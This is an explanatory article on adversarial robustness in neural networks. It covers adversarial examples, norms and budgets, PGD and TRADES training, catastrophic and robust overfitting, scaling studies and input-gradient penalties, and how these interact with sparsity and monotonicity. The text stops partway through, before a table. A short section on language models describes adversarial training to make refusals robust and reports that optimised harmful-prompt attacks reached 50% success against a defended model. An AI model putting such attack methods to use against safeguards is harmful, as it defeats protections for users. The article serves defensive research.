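# Robust training of neural networks and its compatibility with sparsity and monotonicity

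## What do robustness, sparsity and monotonicity mean for a neural network?

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as an image or a loan application, into an output, such as a label or a score. It consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer and applies a nonlinear function to the result, often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a large set of examples.

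A neural network that fits its training examples well can still change its output abruptly a short distance from them, or depend on so many quantities at once that nobody can follow how it works. Robust training methods address the first problem by training the network to keep its answers when its inputs are perturbed or the data shift. Sparsity and monotonicity are constraints that address the second. In a sparse network, many of the parts are zero, and in a monotone network, the output never falls when an input rises. Researchers developed these ideas largely separately, and it is not obvious whether a single network can have all three properties.

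### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the model gets it wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) got a different answer from GoogLeNet, an image classifier, by shifting each pixel value by 0.007, roughly the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The problem is older than deep learning. In its taxonomy, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates the earliest known attacks of this kind to work by Kearns and Li in 1988, followed in 2004 by adversarial examples against linear spam filters.

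The threat model defines "slightly" by specifying the set of changes an attacker may make. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark of robust image classifiers, defines a perturbation δ of an input x with correct label y as successful if δ lies in the allowed set and the model's top-scoring class at x + δ is not y. The allowed set usually contains every δ whose size, in a stated norm, is at most ε, the perturbation budget. Size is the largest change to any single input value under the ℓ∞ norm, and Euclidean length under the ℓ2 norm.

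RobustBench sets ε to 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small colour photographs, and to 4/255 for ℓ∞ on the larger images of ImageNet. A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values, each between 0 and 1. An attacker who changes every value by 8/255 produces a change of ℓ2 length 1.74, far above the ℓ2 limit. An ℓ2 attacker can change a single value by 0.5, about sixteen times the ℓ∞ limit. Neither set of allowed changes contains the other, so a robustness figure means little without its norm and limit.

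Threat models also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, while a black-box attacker can at most send queries and read the answers. Robustness is usually tested with white-box attacks because they come closest to the worst case. Real attackers may not limit their changes by any norm. In a study described by NIST, researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images. Croce and colleagues treat robustness to small ℓp perturbations (the family that includes ℓ∞ and ℓ2) as necessary but not sufficient.

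### A linear score under attack

The worst-case perturbation is easiest to compute for a linear model. Let the score be w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w₅x₅, and suppose an attacker tries to lower it by adding a perturbation δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, so each δᵢ can range between −ε and ε independently of the others. The perturbation changes the score by w₁δ₁ + … + w₅δ₅. The attacker minimizes this sum by setting δᵢ = −ε·sign(wᵢ), which moves every feature by ε against the sign of its weight. Each term then equals −ε|wᵢ|, so the score falls by ε(|w₁| + … + |w₅|) = ε‖w‖₁.

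If w = (3, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) and ε = 0.1, the absolute weights add up to 5, so the attacker can lower the score by 0.5. With w = (3, 0, 0, 0, 0), they add up to 3, so the attacker can lower it by only 0.3. If the model approves applications with positive scores, the attacker can get an applicant with a score of 0.4 rejected under the first set of weights but not the second. However, the four small weights may have captured real information, in which case the sparser model makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

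An ℓ∞ limit on the perturbation therefore gives an ℓ1 norm on the weights. In general, the worst effect of a perturbation of size ε is ε times the dual norm of w, which is the largest value of w·δ over all δ of size at most 1. Under an ℓ2 limit, the δ that maximizes w·δ points along w, and the dual norm is also ℓ2. Under an ℓ1 limit, which restricts the sum of the absolute changes, the attacker changes only the feature with the largest absolute weight, and the dual norm is ℓ∞. The dual of ℓp is ℓq with 1/p + 1/q = 1, and *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) gives an explicit formula for the optimal perturbation under every ℓp limit.

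The choice of norm decides how much the zeros are worth:

| Limit on the perturbation (ε = 0.1) | Dual norm | Loss with w = (3, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) | Loss with w = (3, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| ℓ2 | ℓ2 | 0.316 | 0.3 |
| ℓ1 | ℓ∞ | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Removing the small weights helps considerably against ℓ∞ attacks, which can change every feature, but hardly at all against ℓ2 attacks and not at all against ℓ1 attacks.

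The ℓ∞ loss also grows with the number of features. If n weights have average magnitude m, the loss is εmn, so many changes too small to notice can add up to a large one. Goodfellow and colleagues showed this with a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% under the worst ℓ∞ perturbation with ε = 0.25.

### From the linear score to a network

Over a short enough distance, a network behaves much like a linear function whose weights are the input gradient, which is the derivative of the loss, or of an output, with respect to the input features. The standard quick attack uses this approximation. It computes the gradient of the loss at x and moves every feature by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. Saliency maps, which show how much each input feature influences a prediction, are also commonly drawn by plotting the size of the input gradient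 at each pixel. Attacks and explanations can therefore use the same gradient, which is one reason to expect robust training to affect interpretability.

The Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input anywhere in a region, whereas a gradient describes only one point. For the linear score under ℓ∞, this constant is ‖w‖₁, which is 5 and 3 in the example. In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) distinguish a global constant, valid for all inputs, from a local one, valid on a subset. They note that computing the constant is NP-hard even for the simplest networks. In practice, researchers work with upper bounds. If a score lies more than Kε above the decision threshold, where K is such a bound, no perturbation within the budget can push it below. Such a proof is called certified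 robustness. A bound far above the true constant certifies few inputs, even when the network is stable.

### How researchers measure robustness

Papers on robust training normally report clean accuracy, which is accuracy on unperturbed test data, and robust accuracy, which is accuracy on test data under a stated attack and budget. The true worst-case accuracy is infeasible to compute for networks of useful size, because it requires ruling out errors under every allowed perturbation of every test input. Attacks give an upper bound on it, since a stronger attack might succeed where they fail. Certificates give a lower bound, which Croce and colleagues describe as often far too low, especially when the network was not trained with certification in mind.

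Weak attacks have repeatedly misled researchers about how robust their networks are. The typical cause is gradient masking, where a network appears robust because attacks cannot find useful gradients, even though adversarial examples exist. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) explains one way this happens. When a classifier puts nearly all its probability on the correct class, the gradient of the usual training loss, cross-entropy, becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, leaving the attack with no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's class scores by a large constant produces this effect without changing any predictions. When Croce and Hein instead divided the scores of a published CIFAR-10 model by a constant, the attack that had been failing began to work.

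Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a sequence of four attacks, each run only on the inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the previous attacks. Two are versions of projected gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the input to increase the loss and projects it back into the allowed set after each step. One uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a loss that is unaffected by rescaling the model's outputs. The third attack searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, doesn't use gradients, so it can find adversarial examples for a model that appears robust only because its gradients don't help an attacker. Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to more than 50 published models and reduced the robust accuracy of 13 of them by more than 10%.

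Even AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. One model in RobustBench had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced it to 18.5%, and Croce and colleagues reduced it to 7.4% by restarting Square Attack thirty times. RobustBench now flags models on which Square Attack, which uses no gradients, does noticeably better than the other attacks. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), AutoAttack was still RobustBench's standard tool in September 2026. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 98 CIFAR-10 models under the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The most robust has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy, so AutoAttack finds a perturbation that breaks it for about a fifth of the images it normally classifies correctly.

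Inputs can also differ from the training data without an attacker choosing the difference, for instance when images come from a new source. This is called a distribution shift. Researchers measure its effect as an average. For corrupted images, RobustBench reports plain accuracy over many types and severities of corruption. A network may do well on that average and still fail in the worst case.

### What can be sparse

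"Sparse" describes at least four different properties, which coincide in the linear example. Each zero in w = (3, 0, 0, 0, 0) is both a missing weight and an unused feature. It is also a blank place in the saliency map, because the input gradient of a linear score is w at every input.

A layered network can be sparse in its weights or in its activations, the numbers that its neurons output. Weight sparsity means that some connections have a weight of zero. It is unstructured if the zeros can fall on individual weights anywhere in the network, and structured if whole neurons, filters or channels are removed. Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues (2021), in *Sparsity in Deep Learning*, distinguish this from sparsity that lasts for only one example, which includes activation sparsity. A ReLU neuron outputs zero whenever its weighted sum is negative, so most neurons in a network can output zero even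 when no weights are missing, and different neurons do so for each input. The smoother activation functions common in large language models instead shrink small values without setting them to zero, as Tasou, Mpakos and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference*.

Removing whole neurons also removes their activations, so the two properties overlap. *Ten Lessons We Have Learned in the New "Sparseland"* (2023) stresses that the overlap is partial, because some regular patterns of missing weights leave the number of outputs in a layer unchanged, and some methods compute every activation before discarding most of them.

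For someone reading a credit model, the most important property is sparsity in the input features, and weight sparsity does not ensure it. Suppose a first layer connects 1,000 features to 100 neurons, and an engineer deletes 90% of the 100,000 weights. The remaining 10,000 weights still average ten per feature, so the network could still use every feature. It stops using a feature only when every path from that feature to the output is gone, most simply when all of the feature's first-layer weights are zero.

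Saliency maps can be sparse in another way. The function that returns its largest input has a gradient with a single nonzero entry almost everywhere, so each map shows one feature. Over the whole input space, however, the function depends on every feature. A result about one of these properties, including a result about robustness, does not carry over to the others without further argument.

### Monotonicity, full and partial

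A network that scores loan applications should not lower an applicant's score when their income rises and everything else on the form stays the same. A network that satisfies this for every possible form is monotone in income. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2020) gives the general definition, which splits the features into a chosen group a and the rest b. The network f is partially monotone in a if f(a, b) ≤ f(a′, b) whenever no entry of a exceeds the matching entry of a′. If the group includes all the features, the network is fully monotone. Most applications need partial monotonicity, because some features, such as the applicant's occupation, have no expected direction of effect on the score. If a feature should lower the score, as existing debt should, the same definition applies after flipping the feature's sign.

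For a smooth function, the condition means that the derivative with respect to each chosen feature is never negative. The earlier score with weights (3, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) is monotone in its first, second and fourth features only. The one with weights (3, 0, 0, 0, 0) is monotone in all five, because raising a feature with zero weight does not change the score. A monotone function can still be easy to attack if it changes sharply, as when a score jumps by a hundred points for one extra dollar of income.

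Monotonicity is hard to check because it must hold for every possible input. Liu and colleagues trained a small network on COMPAS, a dataset of scores for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, with a penalty that discouraged violations in four of its 13 features. When they varied each of the four in turn for one record, the output behaved as it should. But they found a second record, no higher on any of the four and identical on the other nine, to which the network gave a higher score. The violation appeared only when several features changed together. A penalty alone therefore doesn't guarantee monotonicity, but a designer can rule out violations by building monotonicity into the network's structure or by proving it after training.

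### Why people want these constraints

Sparsity is appealing partly because readers have limited attention. *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification* (2014) cites the psychological finding that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two, as a reason to keep the number of terms small. Short models are also easier to audit. In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin, Chen and colleagues discuss the proprietary tool behind the COMPAS scores, which could require over 130 variables, so typing errors in court records influenced decisions about people's liberty. They write that the tool appears no more accurate than a decision tree with a couple of variables.

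Monotonicity builds expert knowledge into a model. *Designing Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning Models* (2021) recommends asking experts which features should push the output up or down. Such a rule also suits regulation, because a supervisor can state it in a sentence and an auditor can show that a model violates it with a single pair of applications. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2019), in *MonoNet*, argue that interactions between features make complex models hard to interpret, and that monotonicity lets a person reason about the effect of one feature without tracking the others. This holds only for the direction of the effect, since its size can still depend on the other features.

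A network can be sparse or monotonic without anyone understanding it. Rudin and colleagues say that model builders would not equate interpretability with sparsity, and they ask whether an image classifier that used only a few pixels would be interpretable to anyone. Hoefler and colleagues left open whether sparsity makes networks with millions or billions of weights much easier to interpret. More recently, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that language models trained with sparse weights perform particular tasks with circuits (the parts of the network that carry out the task) roughly 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with the same loss. Because those models were trained to be sparse, the finding is weaker evidence about networks pruned after training to save memory. A monotonic network can also be arbitrarily complex. A lender could prove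 that its network of a million weights never penalises a higher income, but still be unable to tell a rejected applicant how much more income would have been enough.

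## How does adversarial training work?

Adversarial training trains a network on adversarial examples instead of ordinary ones. An attack computes new examples at each training step against the current network, so memorising a fixed set of perturbed inputs is not enough. Goodfellow and colleagues tried a version of this in 2014 with a fast one-step attack. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) introduced the form that most later work still uses.

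### The min-max objective

Ordinary training searches for weights θ that make the loss L(θ, x, y) small on average over inputs x with labels y. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss at x with the largest loss that any allowed perturbation can cause:

min over θ of E [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here S is the set of perturbations in the threat model, such as every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, and E is the average over examples. The inner maximization finds the attacker's worst-case perturbation, and the outer minimization trains the defender's model against it. For a linear score, the worst-case drop is ε‖w‖₁, so adversarial training directly penalizes a large ℓ1 norm of the weights.

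A deep network has no such formula. If training could make the true inner maximum small enough for an input, no allowed perturbation of that input would fool the network. In practice, an attack finds only a lower bound on that maximum, so a network can reach a low training loss and still have adversarial examples that the attack missed.

### One training step

Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD) as the attack. Under an ℓ∞ budget, one training step on a batch of images goes as follows:

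1. Draw a random starting perturbation δ, with every entry between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at x + δ, and move each entry of δ by a fixed amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Clip each entry of δ back to the range from −ε to ε, and keep x + δ within valid pixel values.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack has taken K steps.
5. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the final x + δ, and update the weights to lower the loss.

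Leaving aside the limits on pixel values, steps 2 and 3 amount to

δ ← clip( δ + α · sign(∇L(θ, x + δ, y)), −ε, ε )

with the gradient taken with respect to δ. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues set ε to 8/255, α to 2/255 and K to 7. A pixel value that starts 3/255 above its original, and whose gradient stays positive, moves to 5/255, then 7/255, then stops at the limit of 8/255. Seven steps can carry a value 14/255, nearly the whole width of the allowed range. The recipe has barely changed since. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, used ten steps of ε/4 with the same ε.

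Ordinary training needs one forward and one backward pass through the network per batch. PGD training with K attack steps needs K + 1 such pairs, one for each attack step and one for the weight update. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that an iteration with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one. This is less than the eleven times expected from the number of passes because attack steps can skip computing gradients for the weights.

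### Why the approximation works

Step 5 treats δ as fixed, although the worst perturbation changes whenever the weights do. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth losses, because the gradient at an exact maximizer gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem doesn't strictly apply here, since ReLU networks are not smooth and PGD finds only approximate maximizers.

Mądry and colleagues relied on experiments instead. For several images, they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points in the allowed set. The runs ended at widely separated perturbations, but their losses were very similar, with no outliers. They conjectured that a network robust to PGD would also be robust to any other attack that uses only gradients.

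Later attacks have lowered the measured robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks but have not eliminated it. On a ResNet-18, a common small image classifier, Gonçalves and colleagues measured 49.12% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD and 44.28% under AutoAttack after plain adversarial training. Many defences of the same period did far worse against stronger attacks, and several fell to between 0% and 15% on CIFAR-10.

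The original CIFAR-10 network had 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD, while the same architecture reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues also found that very small networks trained against PGD could predict the same class for every image, even though they could learn the task from ordinary examples. A robust classifier has to keep a cube around each training image on the right side of its decision boundary, which requires a more complicated boundary than separating single points. This is one reason to doubt that a heavily pruned network can be robust.

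### TRADES

Mądry and colleagues' objective has no setting for how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced one by splitting the robust error into two parts. Natural error counts the inputs that the network gets wrong without any attack. Boundary error counts the inputs that it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary. Their method, TRADES, has a term for each:

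min over θ of E [ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over δ ∈ S of L(f(x), f(x + δ)) ]

The second term compares the network's outputs on the original and perturbed inputs, and ignores the label. If a network mistakes a cat for a dog and gives the same output under every allowed perturbation, the second term adds no penalty, so only the first term pushes the network towards the right answer. The comparison usually uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, as in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020).

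TRADES also uses PGD for its attack, but to maximize the second term. The attack starts from a tiny random displacement, because at δ = 0 the two outputs coincide and the gradient is zero. The second term doesn't use labels, so it can also be computed on unlabelled images.

The factor 1/λ, which many later papers call β, sets the balance. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different values and attacked it with 20-step PGD at ε = 0.031, just under 8/255:

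| 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Raising 1/λ in TRADES from 0.1 to 1 increases robust accuracy by 18 points and lowers clean accuracy by about four. Raising it from 1 to 5 adds only six points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by another five. On a larger network with 1/λ = 6, TRADES reached 56.61% robust accuracy, compared with 47.04% for Mądry and colleagues' model under the same kind of attack.

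Reviewing work on robustness testing in *AUTO-ART*, Talluri (2026) describes a 2025 finding that TRADES can produce gradient masking at some combinations of batch size, learning rate and β, which makes robustness harder to measure.

### Single-step training and catastrophic overfitting

Most of the cost of adversarial training comes from the attack, so an obvious saving is to set K to 1. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), Goodfellow and colleagues' quick attack, takes one step of size ε from the original image. For years, networks trained this way turned out to have almost no robustness to PGD. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, showed that the starting point and the step size made the difference. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 and tested them with 50-step PGD and ten restarts:

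| Start of the single step | Step size | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Random | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

In both failures, the network trains only on the corners of the allowed cube. A full step from the original image moves almost every pixel by exactly ε up or down, and a step of 2ε from a random start does the same after clipping. Clean accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, since both failed networks classify ordinary images about as accurately as the others.

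The failure is also sudden. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) follows a ResNet-18 during FGSM training on CIFAR-10. Around epoch 13 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), its accuracy under ten-step PGD drops sharply, while its accuracy under FGSM jumps. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. According to *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), the cause is gradient masking, which the network learns during training. The single-step attack then fails, and training continues as if the network were robust.

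An engineer can catch the collapse by periodically running PGD on a small batch of training images and stopping when accuracy falls. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, stopping this way gave the first failed configuration 38.86% robust accuracy, but only 71.14% clean accuracy. Other remedies try to prevent the collapse. GradAlign trains the network to have similar gradients at clean and perturbed inputs, while another method adds stronger noise and drops the clipping. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) lists several such fixes but says they don't adequately explain the mechanism. Catastrophic overfitting remains a common problem for fast methods, and *SORA* (2026) still includes plain FGSM training as a baseline for it.

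When single-step training works, it is much faster than multi-step training. Wong and colleagues reached 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in about six minutes on one graphics card, while Mądry and colleagues' original code needed more than 80 hours on the same hardware. Much of that speed-up came from better learning-rate schedules and lower-precision arithmetic, which also made PGD training faster. With those improvements, seven-step PGD took 69 minutes and reached 50.69% robust accuracy, more than four points higher than single-step training.

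Wong and colleagues also used exact verification to check the robustness of small networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.1. They proved that 96.8% of test images were safe for the FGSM-trained network and 96.7% for the PGD-trained one, within a percentage point of the estimates from PGD attacks. Exact verification was too slow for larger values of ε or harder datasets.

### Robust overfitting

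Even with a strong attack, training for longer can make a network less robust. In ordinary deep learning, by contrast, test accuracy usually keeps improving or holds steady long after the network fits its training data. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, which lowers the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the learning rate first dropped, then declined to 48.6% by the end of training, while the robust loss on the training images kept falling.

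The same pattern appeared on every dataset they tried, here under ℓ∞ attacks:

| Dataset | ε | Best robust accuracy during training | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

In catastrophic overfitting, a network adapts to a weak attack. Robust overfitting can occur even when the attack is strong, because the network adapts to the particular training images. The remedy is to stop training early. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images, monitored robust accuracy on them and kept the version of the network that scored best, which recovered almost all of the lost robust accuracy.

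With early stopping, plain PGD training reached 57.7%, slightly above the best published result for TRADES with the same architecture and attack. Much of TRADES's apparent advantage had come from comparing a TRADES network saved near its peak with a PGD network trained past its peak.

Rice and colleagues tested the usual remedies for overfitting on a ResNet-18. Early stopping gave 53.1% robust accuracy. An ℓ1 penalty, which pushes weights towards zero, gave 47.0% at the end of training, and two forms of data augmentation gave about 51%. Only adding more data clearly beat early stopping. With 500,000 extra images, labelled by an ordinary classifier, the best network reached 59.8%.

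### More data, better data and larger networks

Later progress on CIFAR-10 has relied heavily on extra data. The dataset has only 50,000 training images, so researchers use generative models to make more. Bartoldson and colleagues trained on 300 million synthetic images and reached 74% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, about three points above the previous record. Training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

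They also measured how robustness depends on network size, the amount of data and its quality. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on datasets of up to 100 million images, and fitted the loss with a formula of the form

L = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data. Both B and E depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones. Poor images therefore slow the gains from adding data and also lower the ceiling. With their worst images, the best use of extra computing power was mostly to enlarge the network. With good ones, it was to increase network size and data at roughly similar rates.

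Even with perfect synthetic data, the fitted curve levels off near 90% robust accuracy. A small study with human participants suggested that this is because some perturbations at ε = 8/255 change what these tiny images show. People no longer agreed with the original label for about 10% of the images that AutoAttack had perturbed to fool the best network, so scoring 100% would mean giving answers that people consider wrong.

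Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance with current methods would take about 10³⁰ operations. They extrapolated far beyond the networks they trained, which all shared one architecture, so the 90% plateau is a better guide to the benchmark's limits than to what future methods can do.

The leaderboard has changed little since then. The top model in Bunzel's comparison, at 75.28%, is MeanSparse, which adds a sparsity step to a robust network. None of the CIFAR-10 models in the comparison is newer than 2024, and their average robust accuracy is 53.44%. On ImageNet, where ε is 4/255, the average over 30 models is 46.69%. Some of the highest-ranked ImageNet models are also related, so they are not independent successes. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) examined the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet models as of February 2025. Seven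 of them were ConvNeXt-L, Swin-L, smaller variants of these two networks, or models built on them.

Researchers continue to report gains from new methods, but the size of the gain depends on the attack used for testing. Gonçalves and colleagues added an activation-rescaling module to an adversarially trained ResNet-18. Robust accuracy rose by 9.5 points under 20-step PGD, but by only 3 points under AutoAttack.

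More data also helps networks trained without adversarial examples, though less. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel et al., 2025) compared 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. It used black-box attacks with no ℓp budget, such as coloured geometric masks laid over the picture. Each tenfold increase in training data was associated with a drop of about 3.2 percentage points in the attacks' success rate, or only about 13 points over the whole range. A tenfold increase in the number of weights was associated with a drop of 13.4 points. Larger models also tended to have more training data, so these simple fits can't fully separate the two effects.

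Data quality also mattered. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, was trained on a curated dataset, and attacks against it succeeded 10.3% of the time. Models trained on about 155 times as much web data were nearly as robust.

### Language models

Text needs a different kind of perturbation because a language model's input consists of tokens (words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary), which cannot change by a small amount such as 8/255. However, the model's first layer converts each token into an embedding, a list of real numbers, and the later layers also compute with continuous values. One form of adversarial training therefore adds δ to the embeddings, or to the activations of a later layer, and runs the same projected gradient steps there. The weight update then trains the model to give the desired response despite the perturbation, for instance to refuse a harmful request. This takes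 much less computation than searching for adversarial text at every training step.

However, a threat model defined on embeddings matches real attacks less closely. Most perturbed embeddings correspond to no text that anyone could type, so the training covers many attacks that cannot happen. A user who rewrites a request or adds a long suffix may also move the embeddings much further than the perturbation budget allows.

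The measured robustness of language models also depends heavily on the attack, as it does for image classifiers. Talluri cites work by Geisler and colleagues on attacks that search for harmful prompts, where changing what the attack optimized raised its success rate against one defended model from 2% to 50%. Increasing model size also improves robustness less reliably than it does for image classifiers. Zimmerli and colleagues cite research that found larger language models were not consistently more robust and that, for a given model size, extra computing power currently helped attackers more than defenders.

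### Attacks outside the threat model

Adversarial training targets the perturbations in S, and its benefit can fade quickly outside that set. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, trained with ε = 0.3, stayed accurate against perturbations up to that size, but its accuracy dropped sharply just above it. An attack limited by a different norm can also produce perturbations outside S.

Talluri describes a benchmark that tested 16 defended models with nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. When the attacker could choose the worst combination for each model, accuracy fell below random guessing. This result depends on how strong the strongest attacks are, but good average accuracy across attacks is clearly a poor guide to accuracy under the worst one. In Talluri's own tests of leading CIFAR-10 models, average and worst-case robustness differed by 23.5 percentage points.

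Adding an attack to the training data helps only as far as the network generalises from it. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 classifiers on images covered with semi-transparent geometric masks. The fine-tuned networks handled masks of different shapes, but masks in a new colour scheme still fooled them.

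## Can penalising input gradients replace adversarial training?

If the loss were exactly linear around each input, a formula would give the worst perturbation, and adversarial training wouldn't need its computationally intensive search for one. Gradient regularisation relies on this idea. It trains on unperturbed examples and adds a penalty on the size of the input gradient. Researchers long considered it much weaker than adversarial training, but in a 2024 ImageNet experiment it came within five percentage points.

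### From the worst case to a penalty

For a small perturbation δ, the loss is approximately

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ · ∇ₓL(x)

This is a linear score in δ, with the input gradient as its weights. As with any linear score, the worst perturbation under an ℓ∞ budget changes it by ε times the ℓ1 norm of the weights, so

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ε‖∇ₓL(x)‖₁

Suppose the loss has a derivative of size 0.01 with respect to each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR image. The ℓ1 norm of the gradient is then 30.7, and an attacker with ε = 8/255 can raise the loss by about 0.96. With cross-entropy loss, this can cut the probability of the correct class from nearly 100% to 38%.

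For other budgets, the dual norm replaces ℓ1, so an ℓ2 budget leads to an ℓ2 penalty. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) showed that for small ε, a penalty with weight ε/2 is equivalent to training on an equal mix of clean examples and one-step adversarial examples. The penalty is a form of adversarial training that replaces the attack with a formula, and it is only as good as the linear approximation behind that formula.

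### Double backpropagation

With the penalty, each training step runs the network forward to get the loss, then backward to get the input gradient. It then adds the gradient's norm to the loss and differentiates the total with respect to the weights. Differentiating the total goes back through both earlier passes, which is why the method is called double backpropagation. *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (Etmann, 2019) describes it as ordinary backpropagation through a network of twice the depth.

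The penalty contains a first derivative with respect to the inputs, so its gradient with respect to the weights contains second derivatives, each taken once with respect to an input and once with respect to a weight. The full matrix of these derivatives would be enormous, but the software never builds it. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) explains that the software records the first backward pass, reduces the result to a single number and differentiates that number.

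A single neuron shows what the second derivatives do. Let its output be v·σ(ux + b), where σ is the activation function. The derivative with respect to the input x is v·u·σ′(ux + b). Differentiating again with respect to the weight u gives

v·σ′(ux + b) + v·u·x·σ″(ux + b)

The first term lets training reduce sensitivity by changing the weight, and the second by moving the neuron to a flatter part of its activation curve. For the bias b, only a term in σ″ remains. ReLU consists of two straight lines, so σ″ is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it is undefined. A penalty on this output's gradient therefore gives no signal for adjusting the bias. A penalty on the gradient of the loss does give some, because the loss is curved.

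### Early results

Drucker and LeCun introduced double backpropagation in 1991, arguing that a network less sensitive to small input changes would generalise better. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Ross and Doshi-Velez, 2017) tested the same squared ℓ2 penalty on input gradients as a defence against adversarial examples. The tests used small convolutional networks on three datasets of digits and letters.

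Their penalised networks were good at resisting adversarial examples made to fool other networks, and generally beat adversarial training once ε exceeded 0.3, the value used in that training. But they seemed vulnerable to white-box attacks. On SVHN, combining the penalty with adversarial training gave the best white-box robustness. The penalty also made input gradients easier to read as explanations. The accuracy tests used one-step attacks, and the competing networks had trained on one-step examples, so we can infer little from them about robustness to PGD.

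Simon-Gabriel and colleagues compared the penalty with PGD training on small ReLU networks for CIFAR-10. The two methods gave equivalent trade-offs between accuracy and vulnerability. But the attacks could change each pixel value by only 0.5% of its range, about a sixth of the usual limit of 8/255, and the linear approximation is most accurate for small changes. Even after PGD training, gradients were also much larger on test images than on training images, which is a problem for any method that controls gradients only at training examples.

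At the full budget, the penalty did worse. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, avoided double backpropagation by measuring the loss at x and at a point a short step h away in the direction of the gradient's sign. The squared difference, divided by h², approximates the penalty up to a constant. On CIFAR-10 networks, this was about 50% faster than double backpropagation. They attacked 1,000 images with four methods and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each:

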